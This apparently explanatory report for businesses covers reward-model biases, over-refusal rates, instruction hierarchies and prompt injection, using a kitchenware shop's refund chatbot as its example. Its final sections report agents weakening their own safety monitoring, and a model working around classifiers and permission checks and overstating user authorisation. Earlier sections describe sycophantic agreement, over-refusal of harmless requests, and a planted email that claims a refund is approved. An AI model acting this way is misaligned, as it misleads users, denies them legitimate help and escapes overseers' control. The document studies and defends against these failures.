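| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

The supervised model, which had trained longest on the written answers, split probability least evenly between the two sentences in each pair, and the model trained with pretraining text split it about as evenly as GPT-3. But choosing between two given sentences is a poor substitute for comparing whole stories or slogans. The training algorithm can also affect variety, according to a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues that Sharma and colleagues cite.

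Some of the variety that a model loses in this training was not useful. When Ouyang and colleagues printed sample outputs, they had to make GPT-3's choice of tokens less random than InstructGPT's because GPT-3's writing was poor otherwise. Many business tasks also need consistency. A company that classifies complaints, for example, wants the same complaint to get the same label every time. When a company does need variety, such as 20 different slogans, asking for all 20 in one prompt may work better than sending the same request 20 times.

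### How well the remedies work

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop answers from growing longer, including a larger KL penalty, discarding long outputs and deducting points for length. None worked on all three tasks. With the length deduction, training failed on two tasks. On the third, the deduction reduced the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the AI annotators preferred the resulting answers to the normally trained model's only 44% of the time. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the bias from the reward model for general questions, but lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

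Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's activations. They found the direction that separated long answers from short ones and removed it, which reduced the length bias without harming accuracy. The method also helped with a bias against uncertainty. Before the change, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method didn't work well for sycophancy, which seems too entangled with other features for such a simple correction.

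Fixing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers also reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They recommend testing the finished language model as well as the reward model, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

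Other remedies are more promising but incomplete:

- Developers can combine several reward models, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. Work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that this reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.
- They can collect new comparisons as the model changes. By Gao and colleagues' formula, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score, though they did not test this.
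- They can ask the reward model to value truth. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation, and the answers that Claude 2's reward model then selected were less sycophantic.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when they were wrong. Models trained on criteria emphasising such values wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had no consistent effect.

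### When a company needs the right answer

Suppose a customer tells the kitchenware shop's chatbot, "I think I have 60 days to return this", when the policy allows 30. A sycophantic model may agree, and the customer will probably give the reply a thumbs-up. If 50 customers a day make this mistake and the model agrees with 15% of them, the shop makes seven or eight false promises a day and still gets excellent satisfaction scores. People can also be poor at noticing sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

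The shop can test for sycophancy with questions whose answers it knows. It should ask each question neutrally, ask it again with a wrong answer suggested by the customer, and then challenge the model's correct reply. Any drop in accuracy from the neutral version measures sycophancy directly, which a satisfaction score can't do. If the shop includes customer profiles in its prompts, it should run the test with and without them, and leave them out of factual questions if they make the answers worse.

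## Harmful, conflicting and planted instructions

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to do what people asked, and the model usually did so even when the result could be harmful, such as writing toxic text on request. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. At the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. The company also conceded in *Our approach to alignment research* that InstructGPT models "don't reliably refuse harmful tasks".

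At first OpenAI dealt with misuse mainly outside the model. Because it sold access through an API, it could forbid some applications, watch for abuse and cut off customers who broke the rules. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this concentrates power in the company that runs the API, since it has to decide which uses to allow.

Developers have since changed the models themselves. They train them to refuse some requests, and to give some people's instructions priority over others'.

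### Refusing harmful requests

Developers can teach refusal with the same steps that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They add harmful requests to the training data, write refusals as example answers, and reward refusing those requests more than helping with them.

Deciding which requests a model should refuse is harder because, as Ouyang and colleagues pointed out, the harm an output does depends on where someone uses it. Toxic comments do damage in a public chatbot, but a company building a filter for such comments may need thousands of them as training examples. OpenAI at first asked labelers whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it required too much guessing about how customers would use the text. A model that sees only the prompt has the same problem, so it will sometimes help with something harmful and sometimes refuse a harmless request. Researchers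 call the second error over-refusal.

Making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably can also make it refuse more harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models from highest to lowest gave the same order on both measures. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

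Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures both errors in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The harmless requests in its test concern the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones. The table gives error rates for the API with no system message and for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where the company adds a system message that includes safety instructions.

| Model | Helped with a harmful request: API | Helped with a harmful request: claude.ai | Refused a harmless request: API | Refused a harmless request: claude.ai |
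|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Every model had a lower error rate for harmful requests and a higher one for harmless requests on claude.ai than in the other setting. But Fable 5 made fewer errors of each kind than Sonnet 5 in both settings, so better training can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

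A company that uses the API writes its own system message, so its results may be closer to the API columns unless it adds safety rules. But Anthropic grades strictly. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to give a drug dose but then explained how to inject more safely, and answers like this could count as harmful.

Even a low over-refusal rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 0.3% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 99 harmful ones and about 300 harmless ones, so three in four refusals would be wrong.

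Refusals are fairly rare in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so not all of these refusals were necessarily errors.

Refusal rates are far higher in some specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, and three of them refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused legitimate requests more often than riskier, borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%). Across all models and levels of risk, 30.2% of responses were refusals and another 15.8% gave only part of the help requested, which a company would miss if it counted only refusals.

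### Filters around the model

Software outside the model can also block a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's own refusals from blocks by the provider's classifier, which can stop a request before or during the reply, and from blocks by a filter that checks finished outputs. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%.

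Together these add up to 23.6%, while Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0.09% for Opus 5 on the API. The two tests used different prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard is designed to provoke over-refusal. Anthropic also ran its test without its production classifiers, which caused nearly three-quarters of the failures on OR-Bench-Hard. A company choosing a model should therefore test the complete service with its own requests.

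Sending a refused prompt again seldom helps. The researchers took harmless prompts that each of six models had refused and sent each one to that model four more times. Depending on the model, only 2% to 14% of the prompts produced both refusals and answers.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its cybersecurity classifiers would block some harmless and borderline requests. It offers vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. This partly solves the problem of context, because Anthropic can check who a customer is instead of guessing from the prompt.

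Over-refusal tests usually count only refusals of safe requests. *Blind Refusal* describes another error, in which a model refuses to help someone get around a rule regardless of whether the rule is fair or its maker had the authority to impose it. Models also have to judge authority when their instructions conflict.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Suppose the kitchenware shop tells its assistant never to give refunds over $50. A customer demands $200 for a set of pans. While looking into the case, the assistant reads an email saying that the refund is approved. Nothing about a $200 refund is harmful in itself, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't settle what it should do. Developers deal with such conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions:

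- The model maker ranks highest. It sets limits for all its customers through training and its usage policies.
- The company that deploys the model comes next. It writes the system message, which here contains the $50 limit.
- The user ranks below the company and gives instructions by sending messages.
- Text that the model merely reads has no authority to give instructions. Emails, web pages, files and the results of software tools can only supply information.

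The model maker's rules neither forbid nor require this refund, so the shop's limit applies. The assistant can discuss the order, explain the limit and pass the case to staff, but it can't pay $200. The email doesn't change this. The customer telling the assistant to follow the email wouldn't change it either, because customers can't pass on authority they don't have.

The email may still be genuine, so the assistant should mention it to staff. If the shop wants managers to be able to lift the limit, the assistant needs a way to check their approval. For example, the shop could add a field to the order system that only managers can change, and state in the system message that the assistant may rely on that field.

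*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, ranks instructions by their source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to follow this ranking using two kinds of generated examples. When a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, the model learned to follow it. When the instruction conflicted with them, the model learned to answer as though the instruction weren't there. The trained model resisted many more attacks, including types left out of training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

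A disadvantage of ranking companies above users is that their interests can differ. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. In tests of honesty under pressure, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system messages telling it to assert something false, when it judged the harm to be low. The model maker's limits are therefore users' main protection against the company whose product they are using.

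### How well models follow the ranking

Small models follow the ranking poorly. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks using software tools, some with conflicting instructions and some without.

| Set-up | Correct when instructions agreed | Correct when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 72.2% | 4.4% |
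| Reasoning before answering | 84.0% | 26.6% |
| Reasoning, with the ranking explained in the prompt | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| After training on conflicts | 84.2% | 38.7% |

Reasoning helped most, possibly because it let the model work out which instruction should take priority. The training covered only conflicts between system and user messages, but it also improved results when the conflict involved text from a tool. The trained model still handled most conflicts incorrectly.

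Conflicting instructions can make a model fail at a task it otherwise does almost perfectly. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested small models on identifying the language of a text. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 100 when it received only that instruction, but 0.6 when lower-ranked text contained a contradictory one. A version of Qwen3 fell from 95.8 to 4.5.

Models also differ in whose instructions they follow. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions about matters such as format and wording. Some tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source made no difference. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, larger ones gave more weight to the system message.

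When the system message and the user conflicted, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 usually followed the user. Researchers could predict from its internal activations which one it would follow. By changing those activations, they raised the share of conflicts in which it obeyed the system message from 13% to 53%. This suggests that developers could correct some failures without teaching the model anything new, although the experiment covered only four conflicts.

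Most companies buy larger models than these, so their results are probably better. But a claim of permission that the model can't verify, like the email about the refund, can still mislead a leading model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, though it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

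A company can test for this before launch with cases like those in *IH-Benchmark* (2026). In some of them, the system message restricts how the model may use a tool, and the user asks for a forbidden action. In others, the user makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of recent emails, but one of the emails contains an instruction. The shop could write similar cases using its own rules and check whether the assistant ever pays more than $50.

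### Planted instructions

The customer who wants $200 could have written the approval email. Prompt injection means putting an instruction into text that a model will later read. The attacker does not need access to the model, since the instruction can be in a web page or an attached document.

Instruction tuning makes models more vulnerable to planted instructions by training them to treat text as a request. Only the markers in a prompt show the model who wrote each part. The damage an attack can do depends on what the model can do. An assistant that only summarises emails might write a false summary, while one that can issue refunds might give away money.

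Anthropic's newer models resist planted instructions better than its older ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed them in response to the model's behavior.

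A low success rate offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.41% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.0041)^{200}\approx 0.56.$$

Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that resists an instruction once is likely to resist similar ones. But attackers choose what to send, so a company can't treat their successes as random errors that will stay rare.

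Companies therefore need limits that don't depend on the model. If the shop's refund software rejects any amount over $50, the assistant can't pay $200 even if it follows the instructions in the email. The software should also limit the number of refunds per order, or a customer could ask for four refunds of $50.

The shop can give the assistant access only to the documents and functions it needs. It can also screen incoming text for likely instructions, although the screen will block some genuine emails. OpenAI has advised asking the user to confirm an action, which works when an outsider has planted an instruction against the user's interests. But this customer is both the user and the attacker and would confirm the $200 refund, so a member of staff has to approve it instead.

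### Instructions that an agent reads too broadly

An agent can also go wrong when it follows an instruction from the right source but takes it to permit more than the person intended. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Anthropic found related behaviour when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Even more rarely, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

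Ranking the sources doesn't prevent this error, because the instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. If the shop told an agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday, the agent might take this as permission to skip the usual checks on refunds. The shop can reduce the risk by naming the checks that must stay in place and giving the agent an account that can't turn them off.
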